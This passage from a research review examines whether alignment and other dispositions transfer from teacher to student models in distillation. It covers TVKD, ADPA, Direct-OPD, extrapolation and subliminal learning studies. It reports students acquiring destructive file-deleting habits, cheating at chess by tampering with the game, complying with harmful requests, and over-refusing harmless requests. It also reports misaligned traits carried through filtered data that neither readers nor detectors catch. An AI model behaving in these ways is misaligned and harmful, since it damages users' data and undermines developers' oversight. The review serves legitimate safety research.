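|---|---|
| Log-probability | 19.56% |
| Log-probability, adjusted for length | 19.72% |
| Total change in the teacher's value | 25.82% |

The paper concludes that the teacher's value is a more accurate estimate of human preference than its log-probabilities. It defines a closely related measure, margin accuracy, as the share of test pairs in which the preferred reply scores higher than the rejected one. By that definition, all three scores rank most pairs the wrong way round, which is worse than guessing, since a guess would be right about half the time. Reversing the log-probability ranking would make it right about 80% of the time.

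Ties might explain part of the low figure for the teacher's value, since a tie doesn't count as a correct ranking. They can't explain the other two figures, because different replies almost never have exactly the same log-probability. Unless Kwon and colleagues computed these accuracies differently, the results count against their conclusion. The third row does confirm that end values vary, because if they were all zero, every pair would tie and the accuracy would be 0%.

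Another of their comparisons replaced $V_T$ with other functions of the state, such as the gap between the teacher's two highest probabilities. Three of the four functions they tried, including $V_T$, had a margin accuracy of exactly 30.23%, but the resulting students scored 3.45, 3.90 and 3.97 on MT-Bench. That spread of 0.52 points is almost twice TVKD's largest lead over DPO. If the invariance guarantee held, all three students would have the same optimum, and the spread would have to come from chance or incomplete training.

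The most direct evidence that the student acquired the teacher's values is that its value function diverged about 3% less from the teacher's when it was trained with TVKD (1.202) than with DPO (1.245). Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that TVKD implicitly models the teacher's reward. They measured the divergence on preferred replies from the training data, so the result is not evidence about new situations. They also give no figure for a student trained by ordinary distillation, which might have moved just as close to the teacher.

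### Scoring tokens by what preference training changed

Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment (ADPA), from early 2025, uses two versions of the teacher, one from before DPO and one from after. The student generates replies to the training prompts, and the method scores tokens at each position by the difference between the two teachers' log-probabilities. Training then raises the student's probability of producing high-scoring tokens.

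This difference is the log-ratio reward, with the teacher's earlier version as the reference policy. Multiplied by $\beta$, it equals $r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$. The first two terms make up the Q-value, so the score is $Q - V$, the token's advantage for the teacher. TVKD's score has the same change in value, $V(s') - V(s)$, but lacks $r$. The $r$ term matters a lot because, over a whole reply, the ADPA scores add up to the reward the teacher learned in preference training, minus a constant for the prompt. An ADPA student can therefore, in principle, acquire the teacher's preferences.

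ADPA calculates the advantage as if the teacher will write the rest of the reply, so it has the problem Sabbaghi and colleagues identified, where good advice for the teacher can be bad for a weaker student.

Kwon and colleagues reproduced ADPA for comparison, with mixed results. On MT-Bench, it scored slightly above DPO when trained on DPO-MIX-7K and 0.2 points below when trained on HelpSteer2. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o mini compared replies side by side, ADPA beat DPO on both datasets, with DPO winning 47.0% and 44.5% of comparisons. TVKD won 52.2% and 54.9% against ADPA. Kwon and colleagues developed a competing method and may not have tuned ADPA as well as their own. Still, the results suggest that a signal that could in theory carry the teacher's preferences had at most a modest effect on a student of this size.

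### Transferring the change without the teacher's limits

An aligned teacher may be weaker than the student, for example when a developer wants to train a small model carefully and then transfer the result to a much larger one. Imitation works badly here because the student also copies the teacher's limitations. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* by transferring only what reinforcement learning changed in the small model.

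Let $\pi_T$ be the small teacher after reinforcement learning, $\pi_{T_0}$ the same model before it, and $\pi_S$ the student at the start. The change in the teacher is

$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_T(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{T_0}(y \mid x)$$

Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD) uses this change as the student's reward, with a KL penalty of strength $\kappa$ that keeps the student near its own starting point:

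$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\Delta(y \mid x)\big] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_S\big)$$

The penalty is essential because without it the student would learn to write rare tokens. For example, a token whose probability reinforcement learning raised from 0.001% to 0.01% has a log-ratio of 2.3, while one raised from 50% to 90% has only 0.6.

This is the same kind of objective as in preference training, with $\Delta$ as the reward, $\pi_S$ as the reference policy and $\kappa$ as the strength of the penalty. The optimum is therefore proportional to $\pi_S \exp(\Delta/\kappa)$, and substituting the definition of $\Delta$ gives

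$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_S(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T_0}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

Suppose a strong student already asks before deleting a file 90% of the time, and training raised a weak teacher's rate from 50% to 75%. A student that imitates the teacher drops to 75%. Direct-OPD with $\kappa = 1$ instead multiplies the student's odds of asking by the same factor that training multiplied the teacher's. The teacher's odds went from 1:1 to 3:1, so the student's go from 9:1 to 27:1, or 96%.

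If the teacher was optimal for some reward $r$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, then $\Delta$ equals $r/\beta$ minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The student's optimum is then proportional to $\pi_S \exp(r/\kappa\beta)$, which is the policy it would have reached by training on $r$ directly. Of the three methods, this one comes closest to having the student optimize the teacher's reward with its own abilities.

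The actual method differs from this ideal. The settings Feng and colleagues list for their own reinforcement learning runs have no KL penalty, so those teachers weren't optimal in the required sense, and the log-ratio partly reflects how long each run lasted. Direct-OPD also credits each token only with its own log-ratio, which leaves out the effect on later tokens, and uses only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position.

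The method also transfers only what the chosen round of training changed, which limits its use for alignment. If the small model already asked before deleting files and reinforcement learning on mathematics did not change that habit, $\Delta$ is zero for that choice and the student learns nothing about it. To transfer alignment, a developer would need checkpoints from before and after alignment training.

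### What Direct-OPD achieved

The main teacher was JustRL-1.5B, an existing model made by training R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Feng and colleagues used the change between these two models to train three students and tested them on AIME competition problems:

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (reinforcement learning) | 28.5% and 51.3% | 24.0% and 37.5% |
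| Qwen3-1.7B (Direct-OPD) | 48.3% and 58.3% | 36.8% and 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B (Direct-OPD) | 56.7% and 63.1% | 40.5% and 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (Direct-OPD) | 72.5% and 77.6% | 65.6% and 68.8% |

R1-Distill-7B gives the clearest comparison because it scored higher than the teacher before training. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered its AIME 2024 score from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the teacher's 51.3%. Direct-OPD, in which the student learned from a different part of the same teacher's behaviour, raised the score to 63.1%.

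Training Qwen3-1.7B this way also took only about four hours on eight processors. Feng and colleagues compare this with an earlier project that used 32 processors for at least a week to reach a similar score by reinforcement learning on the same model. In another experiment, they trained R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning and transferred the change to R1-Distill-7B. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, this produced a better model than training R1-Distill-7B directly, in about half the time.

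To test whether the students were just imitating the teacher indirectly, Feng and colleagues measured how many of the most likely next tokens each student shared with the teacher. The overlap rose when the student came from the same family as the teacher, as expected if it was imitating the teacher. For students with a different style of reasoning, the overlap stayed lower, but their accuracy still improved. This is fairly good evidence that a log-ratio can transfer an improvement separately from a model's style.

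A second pair of teachers, with different training data, gave similar gains. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-7B rose from 56.3% to 61.2% and Qwen3-1.7B rose from 48.3% to 59.0%. Feng and colleagues also applied the two changes to one student in sequence and report that the gains can accumulate. If this also works outside mathematics, a developer could keep a small model's alignment training as a separate change and apply it to each new large model.

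### Amplifying the change

Direct-OPD is closely related to the method Yang and colleagues use to push a student past its teacher. If the student starts as the teacher's earlier version, so that $\pi_S = \pi_{T_0}$, Direct-OPD has the same optimum as their method with $\lambda = 1/\kappa$. Setting $\kappa$ below 1 is then the same as setting $\lambda$ above 1, which they call reward extrapolation.

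Yang and colleagues' extrapolated student beat its teacher on mathematics (48.0% against 46.0%) after 50 steps of distillation. To test whether it did so only because the teacher hadn't finished training, they gave the teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its score only to 46.9%.

They also used extrapolation to combine two teachers, one trained on mathematics and one on programming, in a single student. The student averaged 47.7% on mathematics and 62.0% on programming, above each teacher's score in its own subject (46.0% and 61.2%). Ordinary on-policy distillation gave 46.4% and 60.6%.

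Extrapolation also helped with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and the untrained student as the reference, although the log-ratio then reflects more than the effect of the teacher's training. A 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 25.4%, compared with 23.1% under ordinary on-policy distillation. Yang and colleagues expected the teacher's own earlier version to be a better reference, but couldn't get that version of the 30-billion-parameter model. When they used a smaller teacher they had trained themselves, its earlier version did improve results.

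Later work casts doubt on whether extrapolation is reliable. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* tested it on four pairs of models, again with $\lambda = 1.25$, and every student scored below its teacher. In the worst result, for Qwen3-4B, the student's average fell from 62.8% before training to 48.8% after extrapolation, compared with 65.6% for the teacher.

The paper attributes the damage to noise. Common implementations estimate the log-ratio from one sampled token at a time, and the variance added by extrapolation grows with $(\lambda - 1)^2$, even when the student already matches the teacher. The damage was greatest where reinforcement learning had changed the teacher little. This may explain why the results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose mathematics teacher had improved by about 31 points, compared with 3 to 16 points for the four teachers here. But ordinary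 on-policy distillation also lowered Qwen3-4B's score, to 59.2%, so extrapolation wasn't the only problem in that run.

The paper proposes extrapolating the network's hidden states, the internal representations from which it computes the logits. If $h_T$ is the teacher's hidden state at some point in the text and $h_{T_0}$ is that of its earlier version, the student trains towards

$$h^* = h_T + (\lambda - 1)(h_T - h_{T_0})$$

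The target involves no token sampling, so it has no sampling noise. Students trained this way scored slightly higher on average than their teachers in all four pairs (for example, 66.1% against 65.6% for Qwen3-4B), although in three the difference was within the normal variation between runs.

To check whether the direction of the teacher's change mattered, the researchers replaced it with a random direction of the same length. On R1-Distill-1.5B, matching the teacher's hidden states gave 54.5%, moving past them in a random direction gave 55.0%, and moving past them in the teacher's direction gave 56.4%. The method requires the student to share the teacher's architecture and starting point, so it can't transfer anything to a larger model.

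Extrapolation amplifies everything that training changed, including mistakes. Suppose alignment training raises a teacher's refusal rate on harmless requests from 5% to 20%. The ideal student then refuses 27% of them at $\lambda = 1.25$ and 35% at $\lambda = 1.5$. The paper's ethics statement warns that biases from the teacher's training could grow in this way. It also recommends testing safety separately, because no model has produced the hidden states that the student is trained to reach.

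Overshooting can do harm even in mathematics. When the researchers raised $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 with the older, output-based method, the share of correctly formatted responses fell from 92% to 64%. Yang and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer as $\lambda$ increased, and suggest that the log-ratio may be biased towards longer responses.

### What the tests measured

TVKD and ADPA were tested mainly on chat quality. GPT-4o mini graded the answers on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and a reward model provided a further score. Kwon and colleagues used the same reward model to choose which version of each student to keep, so its scores may partly reflect its own biases.

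The closest test to alignment was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. TVKD students scored 29.9% and 30.8% on the two datasets, barely above the 29.5% and 29.4% of students trained only on instructions. With DPO-MIX-7K, the teacher scored 4.2%, so the student's result can hardly have come from copying the teacher's honesty. A score that low may also mean something went wrong with the test.

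Direct-OPD and the extrapolation methods were tested on competition mathematics, and Yang and colleagues also tested theirs on programming. The reward in these fields is for a correct answer or a working program, and a student scores equally well whether it has acquired the aim of producing one or just better problem-solving habits. The test problems also resemble the training problems, so the aim and the habits would lead to the same actions.

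A more informative experiment would train a small model to ask before deleting files, apply the change to a larger model, and test the larger model on the overwritten report and the deletion the user has already confirmed. None of these papers includes a similar experiment. Direct-OPD would be a suitable method for it because it can separate what the alignment training changed from the small model's other limitations.

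One of Feng and colleagues' results suggests that the log-ratio might be unreliable in such an experiment. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses of up to 6,000 tokens instead of 2,000, it moved further in the direction of the teacher's change, but its accuracy was lower, at 45.6% compared with 48.8%. They suggest that late in a long response the text is unlike anything the small teachers would write, so the log-ratio is large but unreliable. A developer who tried to transfer caution to unfamiliar situations would also be relying on the log-ratio in text unlike the teachers' own.

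## Do a teacher's dispositions pass to students trained on ordinary tasks?

Reward-based methods have less to add if plain imitation already passes on a teacher's dispositions.

### A fondness for owls, learned from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that fitted a strict number format and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second copy came to prefer owls too, although no animal appeared in its training text. They use the term "subliminal learning" for a student picking up a trait from text whose meaning is unrelated to that trait.

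Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in tests with GPT-4.1, student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite.

Misalignment passed to students in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers. Students also became misaligned after training on such a teacher's step-by-step reasoning, even though the researchers had filtered out incorrect and misaligned examples. Language models couldn't reliably detect the trait in the data, and the researchers saw no sign of it when they read examples themselves.

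The effect depends on the teacher and student having matching base models. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also influenced each other, probably because both started from the same checkpoint.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small training step on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. The student must start from the same weights the teacher started from, and the teacher must be only a small step away from those weights.

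For a squared-error loss, the argument is short. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J(x)$ describe how the outputs for an input $x$ respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

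$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J(x)\Delta\|^2\big] \ge 0$$

The student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's training changed none of the outputs that the student sees.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which both start at 0. It outputs the number $w_1 + w_2$, and its liking for owls is $2w_1$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $w_1$ to 1, which also raises its output to 1. A student trained to match that output raises both weights equally, to 0.5, so its liking for owls rises to 1, half the teacher's level. If the student were a different model whose output was $w_2 - w_1$, matching the same number would lower $w_1$ to −0.5, and the student would come to dislike owls.

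The theorem gives only the direction in which the student moves, not how far, and real training takes many steps, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will appear. Training settings also have a large effect. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change every weight freely, and 87% of the time when training could change each weight matrix in only one direction. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of training transferred the preference strongly.

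*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect to a single steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. The prompt about cats pushes the teacher's activations along this direction, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar push. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared.

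More complicated traits can also pass to students. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, steered a teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, then trained students on number lists that the teacher generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

These results make it hard to separate surface behaviour cleanly from values. The surface behaviour here was continuing lists of numbers, and a student that had copied only that would not have gained a preference for owls. The results on inverse reinforcement learning still hold, because number lists place no constraint on the reward for naming an animal. But the student also started from the same weights as the teacher, so it links numbers to animals in the same way. What a dataset transfers therefore depends on the student as well as on the text.

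### Correct answers from careful and careless teachers

Developers often distil between different base models and use useful text rather than random numbers. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested whether dispositions pass to the student under those conditions.

The researchers trained two teachers from Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, each with two endings. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk is gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. During training, they pushed each model's internal activations towards the ending it was not supposed to choose, so that it had to learn the intended choice firmly.

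In ManagerBench, a model running an operation chooses between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of the scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%, and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%. The three models did not differ significantly in knowledge, instruction following or refusal of harmful requests.

The teachers then answered science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer per question from each version. The students therefore all trained on the same questions, and none saw a harmful request or a refusal. The table shows how often the students avoided harm on ManagerBench.

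| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

In each row, one trained teacher raised the student's result above the result with the original teacher, and the other lowered it. The gap between their students was 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Granite. Tang and Yen repeated these two comparisons with two more random seeds and got gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The main result is the largest of the three for both models, but even the smallest gap is substantial.

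Ministral and Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before any training, while Qwen2.5-7B avoided it slightly less often. Training on answers from the original Qwen3-32B increased students' harm avoidance more, by 10 to 21 points.

Students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers showed no consistent difference on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests. Faithful copying would produce this result, because the teachers themselves hardly differed on these tests. On HarmBench, the harm-accepting teacher complied with 5.5% of requests and the harm-avoiding teacher with 5.0%.

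Transfer was weaker from a second pair of teachers, made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. These teachers differed by 27 points in harm avoidance, close to the 31 points between the Qwen3 teachers, but their students differed by only 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause, so a developer can't yet predict which teachers will pass a disposition to which students.

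Later safety training reduced the difference but did not remove it. Tang and Yen took students of the original and harm-accepting teachers and trained them further with DPO on pairs of safer and less safe replies. Harm avoidance rose for all of them, and the gap between the two teachers' students narrowed from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite.

### Where the teachers' words differ

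To find what carried the disposition, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, which were the top choice of the teacher that wrote the answer but not of the other teacher. Only about 2% of tokens qualified. Tang and Yen then trained new students on the same answers, leaving these tokens out of the training loss for some students and an equal number of random tokens out for others.

| Tokens left out of training | Gap for Qwen2.5-7B | Gap for Granite-4.1-8B |
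|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random tokens | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

The result for Granite is convincing because 9.5 points is well below the gap in any of its three ordinary runs, but the drop for Qwen2.5-7B is no larger than the differences between its runs with different seeds. A considerable gap remained for both students, so the other 98% of tokens must carry some of the disposition too.

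The divergence tokens are mostly ordinary words, punctuation and formatting, and Tang and Yen note that none of the most frequent ones concerns harm or safety. But several of the words that most sharply separate the two teachers come from the 22 training scenarios. The harm-avoiding teacher favoured "hold", "outcome" and "alone" in its science answers, and its training endings included holding a risky change, reporting outcomes and judging a practice on its effects alone. The harm-accepting teacher favoured "spread", "round" and "highlights", and had learned to discount spread-out harm, round risks down and highlight a rival tool's risks. Some of what the students learned from may therefore have been verbal habits the teachers picked up from those scenarios. A teacher whose disposition came from ordinary training might leave different or fewer traces in its answers.

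Paraphrasing didn't remove the effect. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite all the answers, then trained every student on every version. In all nine combinations, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often. Qwen2.5-7B's paraphrases were fairly light, since over 90% of the words at divergence positions still appeared in them. The rewriter also added its own bias. Even when trained on Ministral's paraphrases of the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 10 points less often than before training.

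### Teachers that only give scores

In on-policy distillation the student writes all the text, so it can't pick up a disposition from the teacher's wording. Tang and Yen had Qwen2.5-7B and Granite answer the same questions while one of the Qwen3 teachers scored their tokens. Averaged over three seeds, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after training with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% after training with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%.

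This is direct evidence that a teacher's endogenous reward can pass on a disposition, because on-policy distillation is equivalent to training on that reward with the full bonus for randomness. It doesn't suggest that a reward passes on more than text does. The gaps of 7.4 and 9.1 points are less than half of those from training on the teachers' written answers, although the two methods used different settings and Tang and Yen didn't tune the on-policy version. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on the harm-avoiding teacher's scores also worked no better than training on the original model's scores, which gave 35.5%.

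Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared the methods more evenly, using students with the same base model as their teachers. They made each teacher misaligned in one area, such as medical advice, and trained students on harmless prompts. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students then gave misaligned but coherent answers. The students' rate was 6.7% before training, and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

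| What the student learned from | General prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's token probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The teacher's scores alone transferred more misalignment than text on general prompts and about as much on mathematics. The transfer was just as strong when Askin and colleagues removed misaligned answers before each training step, which suggests that the teacher was not merely rewarding bad answers the student occasionally wrote.

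The misalignment followed the type of task more than the subject. A student whose teacher gave bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical critiques. Askin and colleagues then had a teacher misaligned in medical tutoring provide token probabilities for text written by a different model. The student gave misaligned answers to 65.2% of medical tutoring prompts when the teacher had written the text itself, and to 61.5% when a model misaligned in sports summaries had written it. When the sports model provided the probabilities for text written by the medical model, the rate was 5.0%. So the teacher's token probabilities determined what kind of misalignment the student acquired, while the prompts determined how much of it the student acquired.

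Alignment also transferred in this way, and more completely. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher on harmless prompts, the students returned almost to their original behaviour. This is encouraging, but those students had been aligned until shortly before. Aligning a model that was never aligned may be much harder.

### How much of a trait gets through

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how transfer depends on the strength of the teacher's trait. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse by steering its activations away from refusal, and trained a student with the same base model on its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. They then counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with. The transfer ratio compares the student's change with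 the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's compliance} - \text{compliance of a student of the unsteered teacher}}{\text{teacher's compliance} - \text{compliance of the unsteered teacher}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that nothing transferred, and a ratio of 1 means that the student changed as much as the teacher.

| Steering strength | Llama-2-7B: teacher and student | Qwen2.5-7B: teacher and student | Ratio for Llama-2 | Ratio for Qwen2.5 |
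|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% and 2% | 4% and 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% and 1% | 23% and 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% and 5% | 59% and 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% and 25% | 83% and 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% and 33% | 92% and 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

With Qwen2.5, the student's compliance with harmful requests rose steadily with the teacher's. With Llama-2, the student stayed safe even when the teacher complied with 45% of them, but its safety fell suddenly when the teacher's compliance rose further. König and colleagues suggest that small amounts of steering aren't enough to overcome Llama-2's original alignment. They didn't test steering in random directions, so some of the change may come from general damage to the teacher. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's replies were incoherent.

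A student's disposition can shift more than its teacher's. In Tang and Yen's experiment, the harm-avoiding teacher was only 5.7 points more careful than the original Qwen3-32B, but its students were 7 to 13 points more careful than the original model's students. The students' shift was therefore 1.2 to 2.3 times the teacher's, though these ratios are imprecise because the teacher's shift was so small. For the harm-accepting teacher, the ratios are 0.2 to 0.6. So a developer can't infer a student's disposition from the teacher's alone and has to test the student.

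### Agents that delete files

A student model can learn a teacher's tendency to take destructive actions from training examples that contain no such actions. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to choose actions such as deleting a file or terminating an account. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report, and the researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a related word. They trained a student with the same base model on the remaining plans, then gave it ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a reversible step.

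The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase came from the teacher's short plans, which went straight to a single action, rather than from a preference for deletion. A student that acts at once has less chance to find out whether deleting is necessary. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained a control teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions in place of the destructive ones. Its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

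The difference persisted when the students could investigate first and their commands took effect. In that setting, the biased teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model.

Individual students varied widely around the average. Three students trained with different seeds chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the single-step trials. Removing one plan from the second student's training data raised its rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. A developer who trained and tested only one student could easily have concluded that the filter worked.

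Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what carried the bias. The plans that passed the filter favoured less drastic actions than the control teacher's plans did, so copying their visible choices should have made the student more cautious. The filter may have created the signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so which tasks remained may have contained information.

The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions. When a task forbade destruction, nearly every group of students destroyed something in at most 3% of trials, although one group reached 14.1%. What they had acquired was a different default for cases where nobody had told them what to do. (A teacher that was destructive only after a trigger phrase did not pass on that condition.)

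### Why numbers fail between models and ordinary text doesn't

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists didn't carry traits between different base models, whereas Tang and Yen's science answers did. The most likely explanation is that a trait affects a teacher's output in two ways. Some effects come from accidental links within one network, like the link between owls and numbers in the model with two weights, and don't transfer to any other network. Other effects involve the meaning of words, which different models represent in broadly similar ways.

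Blank and colleagues found evidence for the first kind. They took steering vectors for ten traits from Qwen2.5 and another ten from OLMo-3, and tested whether each vector helped its model predict trait-influenced numbers. The vectors helped when the same model had written the numbers, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

*Subliminal Learning Across Models* demonstrates the second kind. Its experiments gave Gemma 3 12B a hidden fondness for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan, had it answer open-ended questions, and filtered out anything that mentioned or implied the subject. Students based on Qwen3 and OLMo2 still came to prefer the subject. Feng, Springer and colleagues report that in similar data from later work, people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference by reading closely. Tang and Yen's answers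 were sentences about science, which left plenty of room for such traces, and some of the telltale words were clearly connected to how the teachers weigh harm.

Feng, Springer and colleagues found that number lists can also carry a preference between different base models, though weakly, so the original null result probably depended partly on how the students were trained. Ordinary text doesn't transfer dispositions between models reliably. When Dang and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5-7B students on the Llama teacher's plans, the students chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials on average, up from 16.2%, but one of them fell to 3.6%. Transfer between different models therefore seems real, but weaker and more erratic than transfer between models that share a base.

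### Is it a value or a habit?

A student of the harm-avoiding teacher might have learned to put more weight on people's safety, or it might also have learned a general preference for whichever option sounds cautious. ManagerBench offers a way to check, because some of its scenarios put only cheap property at risk, where the sensible choice is to pursue the goal. If the student puts more weight on people's safety, its decisions should change much more when people are at risk than when only property is.

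Tang and Yen's figures suggest a general leaning. Qwen2.5-7B gave up its goal to protect property in at most 4.7% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in up to 14.6% after learning from the harm-avoiding one, counting any unreadable answers. The difference in percentage points is smaller than for harm to people, but the rate of a rare choice has less room to change, so comparing odds is fairer.

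| Student | Increase in odds of protecting people | Increase in odds of protecting property |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2 times | 3.4 times |
| Ministral-8B | 2.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 2.7 times | 2.9 times |

For each student, switching from the harm-accepting to the harm-avoiding teacher multiplied both odds by almost the same factor. A uniform push towards caution would produce this pattern, and would fit Blank and colleagues' finding that a single direction in a model's activations carries most of a simple trait.

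The students may still have copied their teachers faithfully. The same comparison between the two Qwen3 teachers gives an increase of 3.9 times for people and 6.7 times for property, so the teachers had also learned broad caution rather than a specific concern for people. Because the teachers didn't clearly have that concern, the experiment can't show that it transfers.

Other results suggest that the transferred trait is loosely defined. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covers preferences for 30 colours among other traits, students sometimes took on a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Tang and Yen tested tool use by giving students the same harmful tool under an alarming name or a harmless-sounding one, and stated its consequences both times. In scenarios where Granite students used any tool, the harm-avoiding teacher's student chose the harmful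 one 68.1% of the time under the alarming name and 80.8% under the harmless-sounding one. The harm-accepting teacher's student chose it 74.7% and 86.4% of the time, respectively. The name thus made about twice as much difference as the teacher, which is hard to explain if the students were concerned about consequences.

Askin and colleagues found that misalignment depends on the type of task, which also looks more like a habit than an aim. A student that aimed to mislead people about medicine could do so in a critique as easily as in advice. But some tasks allow fewer harmful answers that still make sense, which may explain part of the difference.

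Some evidence suggests that what a student acquires can be more structured than a single steering vector. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill that no model could have learned from existing text. A student trained on the teacher's token probabilities for unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs on familiar inputs, about the same as the best single steering vector (39%). On inputs outside the usual range, the student explained 29% and the vector only 11%. But the student acquired a skill rather than a disposition, and the transfer required a shared base model and access to the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers and nothing about their content.

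A better test of values would use decisions in which the cautious-sounding option hurts people. Suppose an assistant that schedules deliveries for a hospital can send a van with a damaged door, or wait for a repair while patients go without medicine. A student that had learned to protect people would send the van, while one that had learned to delay anything risky would wait. The experimenter could also vary the chance of injury and see whether the student's decision changes at roughly the same point as the teacher's. The teacher would have to take these tests first, because it can't pass on a tendency to put patients before caution unless it has one.

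## Which parts of a teacher's alignment are lost in distillation?

Distillation can transfer a general leaning, such as caution, without transferring everything developers trained into the teacher. It can also weaken or remove safeguards the student already had, since many students have had some alignment training beforehand. To tell these losses apart, experimenters have to test the teacher, as well as the student before and after distillation.

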